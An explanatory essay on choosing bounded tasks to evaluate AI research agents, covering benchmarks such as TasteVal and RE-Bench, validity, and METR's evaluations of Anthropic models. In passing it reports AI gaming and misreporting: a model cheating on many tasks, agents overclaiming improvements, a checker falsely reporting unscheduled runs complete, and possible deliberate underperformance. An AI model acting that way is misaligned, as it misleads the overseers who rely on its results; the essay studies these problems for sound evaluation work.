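# Choosing realistic, bounded tasks to evaluate AI research agents, and what the results can show

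## What a research agent is and what its test tasks are made of

An AI research agent is a computer system that carries out research work over many steps. Its central part is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A control program called the scaffold gives the model tools such as a command line and web search, returns the results to it and keeps its notes. Machine learning is a convenient field for testing these agents because its experiments are pieces of code, which an agent can run without a laboratory.

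Developers and outside evaluators want to know how much research these agents can do. Following an agent through a whole research project is slow and expensive, and a quiz tests little of what research involves. Many evaluators therefore build bounded tasks, which have realistic content but a fixed question, budget and grading method.

### One turn of the loop

Take an invented task: lower the loss of a small language model within one day, using one GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip on which language models train). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For every token, which is a word or a piece of one, the model assigns a probability to the token that in fact comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

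$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The geometric average of the probability the model assigns to the correct token is about one in sixty at a loss of 4.10 and about one in forty at 3.70.

The agent begins by reading the instructions, the training script and some of the text. It then proposes an experiment. For example, it might propose shrinking the learning rate, the size of the steps in which training adjusts the model, later in the run. The agent edits the script and starts a run. Forty minutes later, the run ends with a loss of 4.05, compared with 4.10 for the unchanged script. Loss varies a little between runs of the same script, so the improvement may be due to chance. The agent has to decide whether to repeat the run, build on the change or drop it. Only 36 runs of this length fit in a day, so much of the skill lies in choosing which ones to do.

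*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the same loop but splits the work between two agents. The model under test, the "Researcher", describes each experiment in words and never touches the code. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs the experiment and reports the numbers without interpreting them, so a model with good ideas loses little by programming badly. In a sample exchange, the task is to choose training text in nine languages. The Researcher starts with a deliberately simple run that uses an equal share of each language, no filtering and default settings, which gives it a baseline for later runs. While an experiment runs, the Researcher can read papers, watch the training curves or cancel the run. After each report, it picks the next experiment, until the budget runs out.

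### The parts of a task

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) represents a task as a triple (R, T, g). R is a repository with the starting code, T is a description of the goal and its constraints, and g is a grader that scores whatever the agent leaves in its workspace. A task can also have a budget of time and money. The table below uses a finer division to show more clearly how a task works. It compares the invented task with the nine-language one, whose instructions Jaffe and Sherburn print in full.

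| Part | Invented task | Sample task by Jaffe and Sherburn |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Reach the lowest loss on hidden text; leave the scorer alone | Select 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion, so that a small model trained on them reaches the lowest loss |
| Starting code | A working training script, open to any change | A fixed training script with a few adjustable settings |
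| Data | A folder of web text | Unfiltered web pages, from 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin to 12 million of Zulu |
| Tools | Command line, text editor, one GPU | The coding agent, one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre GPU), the internet |
| Budget | 24 hours | 40 hours of GPU use |
| Scorer | A script that computes the loss on the hidden text | A script that averages the loss over nine languages; the agent sees its score on one set of texts, and a hidden set decides the result |
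| Baseline | Starting script: 4.10; human expert: 3.70 | In the benchmark's own tasks, a weak hand-made submission and the best attempt by at least two experts |

Small changes to one part can alter what the task tests. In the nine-language task, the agent may use other models to rank documents, but not to write new ones. Without that rule, the easiest way to get a low loss might be to have a stronger model write the training text, and the task would no longer test data selection. The scoring also affects what the agent has to do. All nine languages count equally, but an equal share of the budget is about 55 million tokens and the pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the agent must either repeat the Zulu pages four or five times or give Zulu a smaller share.

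A final loss of 3.80 on the invented task is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the starting script's loss of 4.10 counts as 0 and the expert's 3.70 counts as 1, the agent's score is (3.80 − 4.10) / (3.70 − 4.10) = 0.75, which means the agent closed three quarters of the gap between them.

### From toy benchmark to real project

Tests of research ability range from small artificial problems to research itself. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) divides a similar range into five levels: single questions with answers, open-ended chat, agent benchmarks that look only at the outcome, agent benchmarks whose evaluators also read the logs, and "open-world evaluations", which are long, messy tasks in real settings. A test's level depends on how open its setting is, how long and complex the work is, how many tasks there are,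 whether people may step in, and whether the agent is judged by a number or by a close reading of what it did, with no single feature being decisive. The invented task has a sealed environment and produces one number, so it belongs at the third level, or at the fourth if somebody reads the logs.

A toy benchmark is a small, simplified problem set. A toy version of the invented task might show the agent two training scripts and ask which reaches the lower loss. Such tests are cheap. Garikaparthi and colleagues list a cost of about $1 for ML-Bench, in which agents write code and commands for existing machine-learning repositories. At that price, evaluators can afford many problems and repetitions, which makes comparisons between models more precise. But toy benchmarks leave out most of the loop, because the agent never has to spread a budget over dozens of experiments or recover from a bad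 idea. Some simplification is the norm across language-model benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 of them and found that fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

Realistic bounded tasks cost a few hundred times as much at the upper end. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the best performer was Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and its runs cost $282 each on average. Six runs on each of seven tasks (the model refused an eighth task) cost nearly $12,000. A human expert's run cost $9,123, including salary, and each task took about 30 hours to design and build. These tasks cover the whole research loop but leave out parts of a researcher's job. Someone else has already picked the problem and supplied a quick, clean measure of progress, and the agent has no colleagues to coordinate with. The work also fits on one chip,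 whereas training a leading language model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, as König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*.

A real project keeps these difficulties, which make it more expensive to run. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents built a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, for about $20,000. The results are also harder to interpret. Evaluators often have only a single run, which nobody can repeat under the same conditions, and two runs by one agent may differ more than runs by two different agents. People also step in when the agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a test meant to keep out bots. This helps to show the best an agent can do, but makes it harder to tell which work was the agent's.

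Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate how well agents would do at real work. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train on, so an agent's score can rise without a matching gain in wider ability. Scores can also be too low, because a capable agent can fail when it hits a limit on web requests, or have too small a budget to show what it would achieve with more time.

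A task's size does not determine how evaluators grade it. A program can score the result of a verifiable task, such as a model's loss. On an open-ended task, the agent must also work out what counts as a good answer, so people have to judge it. "Find out why this model's loss stops falling" is open-ended even on one GPU with a fixed deadline. The line between the two types can depend on the grading method. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for expert graders, but evaluators commonly report results from a version that a language model grades.

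Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that verifiable tasks miss a large part of research, because an agent cannot find the right hypotheses, or judge what evidence would settle a question, by improving a score step by step. They also concede that they have seen no evidence of how much frontier AI development is open-ended, as opposed to steady improvement on well-specified measures. If most of it is steady improvement, verifiable tasks cover more of the work than their critics acknowledge.

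### From competitions to open questions

The early benchmarks drew on machine-learning competitions, mainly those on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. MLAgentBench had 13 tasks, some of them from Kaggle. It supplied a simple working solution and counted an improvement of at least 10 percent as success. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used 75 Kaggle competitions and supplied no starting solution. Each task consisted of a description, a dataset, grading code and the leaderboard of human competitors. The agent had 24 hours and one GPU per competition, so a single pass through the benchmark took 1,800 GPU hours. The main score was the share of attempts good enough for at least a bronze medal, and OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with 16.9 percent. That figure is now out of date. A year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported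 a system that beat every rival in its comparison on all of the benchmark's measures. Competitions offered real problems and a ready-made human ranking, but their solutions were public and their data clean. As Chan and colleagues acknowledged, finding the right data and measure is often part of real AI research. Researchers then built problems by hand, as in RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, and later in TasteVal. Garikaparthi and colleagues took recent conference papers and removed the authors' method from the code, leaving the agent to find its own. By 2026, Kirgis and colleagues were giving agents the open questions behind unpublished papers, with the papers' authors as graders.

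### Three kinds of validity

A score of 0.75 on the invented task describes one agent's performance on one task. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score at best measures performance relative to a specific dataset and learning problem, and that any larger claim needs further assumptions. Psychologists, who have long had to defend tests of things nobody can observe directly, group such assumptions under the term "validity".

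Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. It was very poor in τ-bench, which tests how agents handle requests from airline customers. Some requests are impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is that nothing happens. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that only returned empty responses passed 38 percent of the tasks and beat an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A research task can have the same problem less visibly, for instance when an agent earns its score by trying one setting after another and evaluators describe the result as scientific judgment.

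A test has internal validity if the factor under study, and not something else in the set-up, produced the result. Differences between scaffolds are a common threat to it. In the tests by Chan and colleagues, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7 percent of attempts with a scaffold made for Kaggle, 4.4 percent with one general-purpose scaffold and 0.8 percent with another. If an evaluator had run two equally able models in different scaffolds, their scores could have differed tenfold. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) treats internal validity as a prerequisite for construct validity, which seems right, since a score with an unknown cause can hardly be evidence of an ability. Usage of the term varies. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) counts having too few test examples as a problem of internal validity, while König and colleagues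 put such sampling problems under a separate term, statistical validity.

External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the tasks, budgets and settings tested. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, for example, came close to the best human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, where they estimated that it needed about a fifth more computing to reach the same scores. But when the same model wrote papers on two open questions for Kirgis and colleagues, the expert graders rejected both. The set-ups differed in more than the kind of question, so the contrast does not show what caused the different results, but it is a reason not to assume that near-expert scores on bounded tasks mean near-expert research.

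The same hazard applies to the agent's own discoveries. König and colleagues cite work in which small models were no longer reliable for choosing training data once other training settings changed. An agent could do excellent work on the nine-language task and still select text that is useless for a large model.

### Why the choice of task matters now

These distinctions now have practical consequences. Opus 5.5 matched the expert baseline in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests with less than half the computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all track automated AI research in their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a more capable model would require. Chan and colleagues offered MLE-bench as one way to track it.

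Forecasters also use the results. Jaffe and Sherburn put the rate of improvement on their eight tasks into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI development, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that skill on one-GPU tasks with quick scoring improves at the same rate as skill in frontier research.

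Governments may need similar evidence when they decide what companies must report or how much human involvement to require. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking agents' scores on research tasks alongside other measures, such as how researchers spend their time and which decisions they leave to AI. It recommends the other measures because raw benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

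## Deciding what conclusion the task must support

Evaluators need to decide what conclusion a task must support before they choose the task. Suppose an agent scores 0.75 on the invented task, three quarters of the way from the starting script to the human expert, and a rival agent scores 0.60 under the same conditions. These scores help a company choose between the two agents. They are much less useful to a company that wants to replace its research staff, and almost no use for estimating how much faster the staff would work with the agent's help, because none of the staff took part in the test.

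### From a score to a claim

Educational testers have dealt with this problem for decades. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity* (1989) that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, and not to the test itself. The same exam can be good evidence that pupils know the syllabus and poor evidence that they would make good engineers. Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), turned this idea into a procedure. The tester writes out each inference between the performance and the final decision, then looks for evidence for each, with most effort on the doubtful ones. For the invented task, the chain might run as follows:

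1. **Scoring.** The agent's final loss of 3.80 earns it 0.75. This holds only if the script computes the loss correctly and the agent has not tampered with it.
2. **Generalization.** The agent would average about 0.75 over repeated runs and similar tasks. A single run cannot show this.
3. **Extrapolation.** The agent would do about as well at improving a company's real training runs. Evidence for this has to come from outside the test.
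4. **Decision.** The company should let the agent run experiments unattended, or should tighten its security. This step also depends on how much a mistake would cost.

The steps up to generalization are enough to support a claim that one agent beats another on such tasks. Claims about jobs or the pace of research also require extrapolation, the step that a bounded task supports least.

### Five kinds of conclusion

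| Conclusion | What the task must have | What would defeat the inference |
|---|---|---|
| One agent is better than another | The same limits and scoring for both, room for scores to differ, and repeated runs | A scaffold that suits one model; scores bunched at the top or bottom; luck |
| An agent reaches a human level | Skilled people on the same task, a stated level (such as the median expert) and a stated resource held equal | Weak or poorly motivated experts; a solution the agent has already seen; a budget that favours one side |
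| Ability is growing at some rate | A scale that stays comparable from one generation of models to the next, and tasks of widely varying difficulty | Tasks that every new model solves; a change of scaffold, budget or scoring along the way |
| An agent cannot yet do a job | Tasks easier than the job that call for skills the job requires, and a serious effort to get the agent's best work | Poor tools or prompts; a faulty task; an agent that underperforms on purpose |
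| An agent will speed up research by some amount | People working with different levels of AI help, assigned at random, and a measure of the time they take to reach equal results | Work unlike the researchers' usual work; delays elsewhere, such as a wait for computing |

Ranking agents is the least demanding of these. The AI company Prime Intellect compared models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 training steps and the human record was 2,600, so an agent's score was the share of those 690 steps it saved. Agents in earlier experiments had struggled to find new ideas, perhaps because they concentrated on changes that other competitors had already proposed. This time the company therefore cut off internet access. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the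 other models. The result supports a ranking on this kind of work, but not a claim about originality, because no run produced a fundamentally new method.

Whether an agent reaches a human level can depend on how much it may spend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, has proposed a way to measure this. Let $h(c)$ and $a(c)$ be the performance that people and agents reach at a total cost of $c$, including labour, computing and payments for the model. The "expenditure horizon" that METR (2026) defined is the budget $c^*$ at which the two curves cross:

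$$h(c^*) = a(c^*)$$

Agents are better value than people only below that budget. METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent could therefore match people on a small budget and fall short of them on a large one, so a claim that an agent performs at a human level is incomplete without the budget.

To measure growth, METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models' abilities relevant to AI research and development (AI R&D) are growing fast but becoming harder to measure. Time horizon estimates can be fragile. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on many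 tasks. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270, a difference of over four doublings. Dropping them gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust, and instead used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That may well have been right, but an argument from the trend is weakest when a model departs from the trend, which is also when measuring growth matters most.

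Estimating how much a model speeds up people's work requires an experiment with people in it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours of active work speeding up a fine-tuning script, which further trains an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 (8 / 4.4). This result compares two models on one task, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it, or how much faster a whole research programme would go.

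Asking people for estimates is cheaper but can mislead. In a randomized trial in early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The 19 percent figure is out of date because today's models are far stronger, but the gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured times is still a reason for caution about surveys.

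### RE-Bench and the argument from failure

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, shows how a test can support the conclusion that agents cannot yet do a job. It has seven environments, each a self-contained research-engineering problem with its own scoring. The goal is to make a program run faster in some environments, and to lower a model's loss or raise its win rate in others. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts and compared them with agents' attempts under the same conditions.

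Neev Parikh of METR explained the design in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. METR wanted a "low floor", so that people would make some progress early, and a "high ceiling", so that even the best could still improve after eight hours. The experts' results fit that aim. METR reported that 82 percent of their attempts scored above zero, but only 24 percent matched or beat its own strong solutions. No environment needed more than eight GPUs, and METR avoided problems whose solutions were widely available online.

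The argument from failure assumes that an agent able to replace AI researchers should be able to do this kind of engineering, since it is part of their job. The environments are also easier than the job, as bounded tasks usually are. So if agents do much worse on them than experts with equal resources, they probably cannot replace the experts. METR's 2024 results were less clear-cut, because agents did better than experts on short time budgets and worse on long ones.

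The argument works much better in one direction than the other. Let $C$ mean that an agent can do the job and $F$ that it fails the test. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the agent is capable after a failure:

$$\frac{P(C\mid F)}{P(\neg C\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid C)}{P(F\mid \neg C)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}$$

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator thinks an agent is equally likely to be capable or incapable of the job. The test is fairly easy, so a capable agent would fail it 5 percent of the time and an incapable one 20 percent. A failure lowers the probability that the agent is capable from 50 to 20 percent. A pass raises it only to 54 percent, because most incapable agents pass too.

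Now suppose the agent has bad tools and too little time, so that a capable agent would fail 40 percent of the time and an incapable one 50 percent. A failure then lowers the probability that the agent is capable only to 44 percent. The argument therefore depends on elicitation, the effort put into prompts, tools and budget to get a model's best performance. METR stressed that its elicitation for RE-Bench was limited. A poor score was therefore some evidence about the agents as METR had set them up, and weaker evidence about what the same models could have done with better elicitation.

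Equal resources are also hard to define. METR gave people and agents equal time because that was the simplest comparison to get right, but Parikh said that an hour of human work cost much more than an hour of an agent's. A company that wanted to replace researchers could run an agent for longer, or run twenty copies and keep the best result. METR found that taking the best of several runs raised the agents' scores considerably. To conclude that agents can't replace researchers, evaluators would have to show that agents still fail with as much time and as many copies as a company could afford.

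RE-Bench can no longer provide much evidence that AI agents cannot replace researchers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which compiles pass-or-fail results from METR's published logs, reports a success rate of 0.62 on the seven environments for Opus 4.5 and 0.97 for its successor, Opus 4.6. Passing is a cruder standard than RE-Bench's original scores, which still leave room for improvement. But once a model passes nearly everything, few failures remain as evidence against replacement, and its success is only weak evidence that it could do a researcher's job.

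METR (2026) had the same problem with harder tasks. In June 2026, it ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks did not provide one. METR saw the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on a more open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. It concluded that Mythos 5 could probably not "fully and reliably automate" R&D on frontier projects that take several weeks. This conclusion would still be true if the model could automate most of the work, automate all of it unreliably, or complete shorter projects by itself.

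### How METR evaluates models before release

METR (2026) began its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 with the claims it wanted to test. It tried to assess whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that work while the company was developing the model. METR also limited what readers could infer from the results. It did not aim to check Anthropic's compliance with any threshold in the company's policies, or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, such as a tendency to act as its developers intend.

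METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the public competition, tests whether an agent can improve a measurable result. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation tests reasoning about concepts, which a speedrun hardly tests. But no task could settle whether AI had already sped up Anthropic's work, because that depends on what had already happened at the company. Even the claim about Opus 5.5 depends partly on how Anthropic's staff would use the model, so METR needed other evidence as well.

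In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, METR (2026) relied mainly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It supplemented these with its own tests, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. The trends and Anthropic's information cover far more than METR could test in ten days, but much of this evidence comes from the company whose model METR was evaluating.

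METR (2026) reached two conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and was more confident in the first. It believed that the model was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". This ranking covers only tasks with checkable results, and METR based it mainly on the speedrun, the questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR was "uncertain" whether the model could fully automate AI R&D but thought it "unlikely". The difference in confidence fits the evidence, since a speedrun can show that one model beats another much more directly than it can show what a model is unable to do.

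METR worked on all three evaluations without pay. It wrote the first draft of each summary, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the purposes of the work included testing such arrangements with outside evaluators and learning what the models can do.

The developer takes the last step in Kane's chain, from a claim to a decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as far from substituting for the company's researchers, and reports no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing was "consistent with this determination". Consistency is an easy standard to meet, though, and METR had not set out to test the model against Anthropic's thresholds.

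In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating R&D. Most of its evaluations had become too easy, so its claim that the models could not do a researcher's job rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, and that AI could greatly accelerate research before it automated all of it. Evidence that the models could not fully replace researchers therefore did not address the part of the risk that came from faster research.

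METR reviewed Anthropic's next risk assessment, from August 2026, using a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data that Anthropic provided. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), disputing Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automated R&D. He cited an estimate that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three. The estimate came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Because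 the estimate is so close to two and so uncertain, it cannot settle whether the pace of research has doubled.

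## Which behaviours each kind of task can reveal

Research consists of several behaviours, and a claim about an agent's ability usually concerns only some of them. Eight come up often:

- implementing an idea, by writing code that runs and does what the idea calls for
- tuning, which means adjusting settings until a score improves
- choosing which experiments deserve a share of the budget
- interpreting noisy results
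- judging research proposals before anyone carries them out
- picking problems that are worth solving
- respecting decisions that a project has already made
- abandoning an approach that is failing

A single final score does not distinguish most of these behaviours. Suppose each helpful change to the invented training script lowers the loss by 0.10. Agent A is a reliable programmer and completes all 36 runs that fit in the budget, but only one in twelve of its ideas helps. Agent B's code often crashes, so it completes only 12 runs, but one in four of its ideas helps. Both make three improvements, finish at 3.80 and score 0.75. A company with good engineers and few ideas would want B, but it could not identify B from the score.

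The competition tasks in MLE-bench and the engineering tasks in RE-Bench both have this limitation, and the way people build agents makes it worse. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), most research agents decide which ideas to keep by running every candidate, so an agent can make up for poor choices by running many experiments that each take little compute.

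Evaluators can partly separate the behaviours after the runs. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), researchers let Opus 4.6 work freely on scientific machine-learning problems, then limited it to tuning settings on the same budget. Any extra gain from working freely must come from something other than tuning, or from luck. Repeated runs helped to separate these gains, because improvements from engineering, such as switching to a stronger existing model, reappeared from run to run, while those that depended on an insight varied more. Evaluators can also sort errors by the stage of research at which they occur. When agents tried to rediscover published findings in *FIRE-Bench* (2026), their main errors were in planning the research and drawing conclusions.

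### TasteVal: designing experiments without writing code

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark, TasteVal, fixes the problem and tests only the last two abilities. The model under test, called the Researcher, leaves all programming to a coding agent called the Coder. The Coder is always Opus 4.8, and it is not told whether its instructions come from a model or a human expert.

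One cycle of the nine-language task illustrates this separation. The first run is simple, with an equal share of each language. The Researcher specifies how to order the documents, how to repeat the scarce Zulu and Basque pages, how to shuffle, and which measurements to report, but sends no code.

A monitor, another language model, reads this description first. It would reject code or a plan so vague that the Coder had to make research decisions, but this plan passes. The Coder then writes the program that selects the documents, trains the model and scores it. A second monitor checks the Coder's report for hidden scores and research advice. The Researcher then sees nine losses and their average, and has to work out alone whether Zulu should get a larger or smaller share next time.

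Without these rules, a good Coder could make a vague plan work, or a Researcher who programs well could gain an advantage by sending code. But the rules also test whether the Researcher can write complete instructions. In the best human runs, the monitor rejected between five and six of about 49 proposed experiments per run, compared with one rejection in every two runs for Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejections of human proposals were for missing details. Rejected plans used no GPU time and became much rarer as the experts gained practice, so the rejections probably did little to lower their scores.

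A more serious worry is that the split hides things a good researcher would use, such as the code and the raw logs. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent, six times on each of the eight tasks. They measured its performance with the compute multiplier, which is the compute an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the agent needs. The multiplier was 0.84 with the split and 0.80 without it, a ratio of 1.05 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.67. The check found no sign that the split hurts performance, but it was too imprecise to rule out a reduction in the multiplier of up to about 30 percent.

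The single agent did about three times as many training runs as the split set-up, scored its work about half as often and was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the visible score. It cost $101 per run instead of $190. So two set-ups can produce nearly the same score through quite different behaviour. The check also provides little evidence about models that program badly, because Opus 4.8 wrote the code in both set-ups. A model with good ideas but weak programming would presumably gain much more from the split.

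### Tuning, combining and inventing

TasteVal removes coding from the score but still mixes choosing experiments, tuning and interpreting results. To see what kind of ideas the scores came from, Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. They used the model Fable 5.0, which could search the web for earlier work, to sort them into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Share of human submissions |
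|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published components in a way not found in the literature | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed component | 8% |
| Invented | Has at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature | 0% |

None of the models' 540 submissions was classed as Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments, including failed attempts, from the top tenth of runs. Most submissions were Tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 and Composed in runs above that level. High scores on TasteVal therefore seem to require more than adjusting settings.

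The human experts invented nothing either, so these results don't show that the models cannot invent. With 40 GPU hours and a score that rewards any improvement, combining known methods may be the better strategy. A test of invention would need problems that known methods cannot solve but that at least some people can solve by finding a new method.

### Choosing experiments before they run

Other tests isolate the choice of experiments by having the agent choose before any results exist. In *rTaste* (2026), a model proposes five small experiments, forecasts whether each will meet a threshold set in advance, and ranks them. The forecasts help to show whether an agent would waste its budget on an experiment with an obvious outcome, or on one about which it is confidently wrong. On average, a team of agents proposed no measurably better experiments than a single agent built on the same model.

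*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes an even narrower task. The model receives a hypothesis, the evidence so far and a numbered list of possible experiments, and picks the one whose result would most change the estimated probability that the hypothesis is true. Suppose that probability is 50 percent. An experiment that succeeds 90 percent of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true leaves it unchanged. One that succeeds 80 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 20 percent if it is false moves the probability to 80 or 20 percent, depending on the result. The same separate system tracks these changes for every method of choosing experiments, so differences in the outcome reflect the choices.

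Prediction is a closely related skill, since an agent that can foresee an experiment's result does not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict the scores. The simplest guess is that the next score will equal the last one. Models have closed about half the gap between that guess's error and the unavoidable error from randomness in training and scoring.

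These tests separate choosing from coding and tuning more cleanly than TasteVal does, but they leave out more of the work. A model picking from a list doesn't have to come up with the candidates, and a model ranking five experiments doesn't have to revise its plan after the first result.

### Telling an improvement from luck

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the human experts with the strongest runs first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a training run.

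This can matter a lot. Suppose that the loss on the invented task varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.025, and that an agent tries 36 changes, none of which has any effect. The lowest of 36 such results will on average be about 2.1 standard deviations below the mean, or about 0.05. Starting from a loss of 4.10, the agent would see a best result of about 4.05 although nothing had improved. Repeating a run reduces the noise. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one run, the average of $n$ independent runs has a standard deviation of

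$$\sigma_{\text{average}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Running the same script four times would halve the noise to 0.0125, but the agent could have used three of those runs to test other ideas. Deciding when to repeat a run is therefore part of choosing experiments as well as interpreting them.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compares what agents concluded from their experiments with the real results. In 85 percent of experiments on a speedrun, the agent reached a verdict and never withdrew it. These verdicts were somewhat informative, but agents claimed improvements several times more often than they occurred. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that was not real. On Chip-Bench, another set of tasks, experiments that agents called improvements were no more likely to beat the best result so far than experiments they had said nothing about.

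A final score may show little of this, because an agent can waste most of its follow-up experiments and still submit one good result. Evaluators need a record of every experiment and of what the agent concluded from it. Sometimes they must also check whether the experiments took place. Researchers inspected 64 submissions by hand for *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, and found that agents often checked their own work too leniently. In one case, an agent's checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned experiments.

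### Knowing when to give up

An agent's logs also provide evidence of whether it abandons failing approaches. In the best human runs on TasteVal, people cancelled more than five experiments per run on average, while Fable 5.1 cancelled fewer than one, usually because of a bug. This is partly because Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

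This habit can depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a scaffold that made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model then commonly wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.25 with the ordinary scaffold.

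Small tasks can directly test an agent's decision to give up. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents 82 tasks built around mistakes that agents make and people easily avoid. In one task, the agent receives logs from five rounds of unsuccessful tuning and must judge whether the team should continue or change direction. Another tests whether an agent proposes a rejected idea again in different words. In a third, the agent reviews a paper in which every reported result ends in the same digits, an obvious sign that the data are fabricated. Most agents found smaller flaws but missed this one. The best combination of model and scaffold passed 68.3 percent of all tasks. It used Opus 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken.

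A task focused on one decision can give that decision away. In the tuning task, the agent is asked outright whether it is time to stop, while a working agent has to think of that question itself, often about its own idea. The problem is worse in a task on selective reporting, where a supervisor tells the agent to report only the one significant result out of twelve experiments, with a p-value of 0.031. A standard correction for twelve comparisons lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.05 / 12, or about 0.0042, so the result no longer counts as significant. But the instructions that Wang and colleagues print already contain the corrected threshold and describe the practice as selective reporting, so an agent could pass by following the hint.

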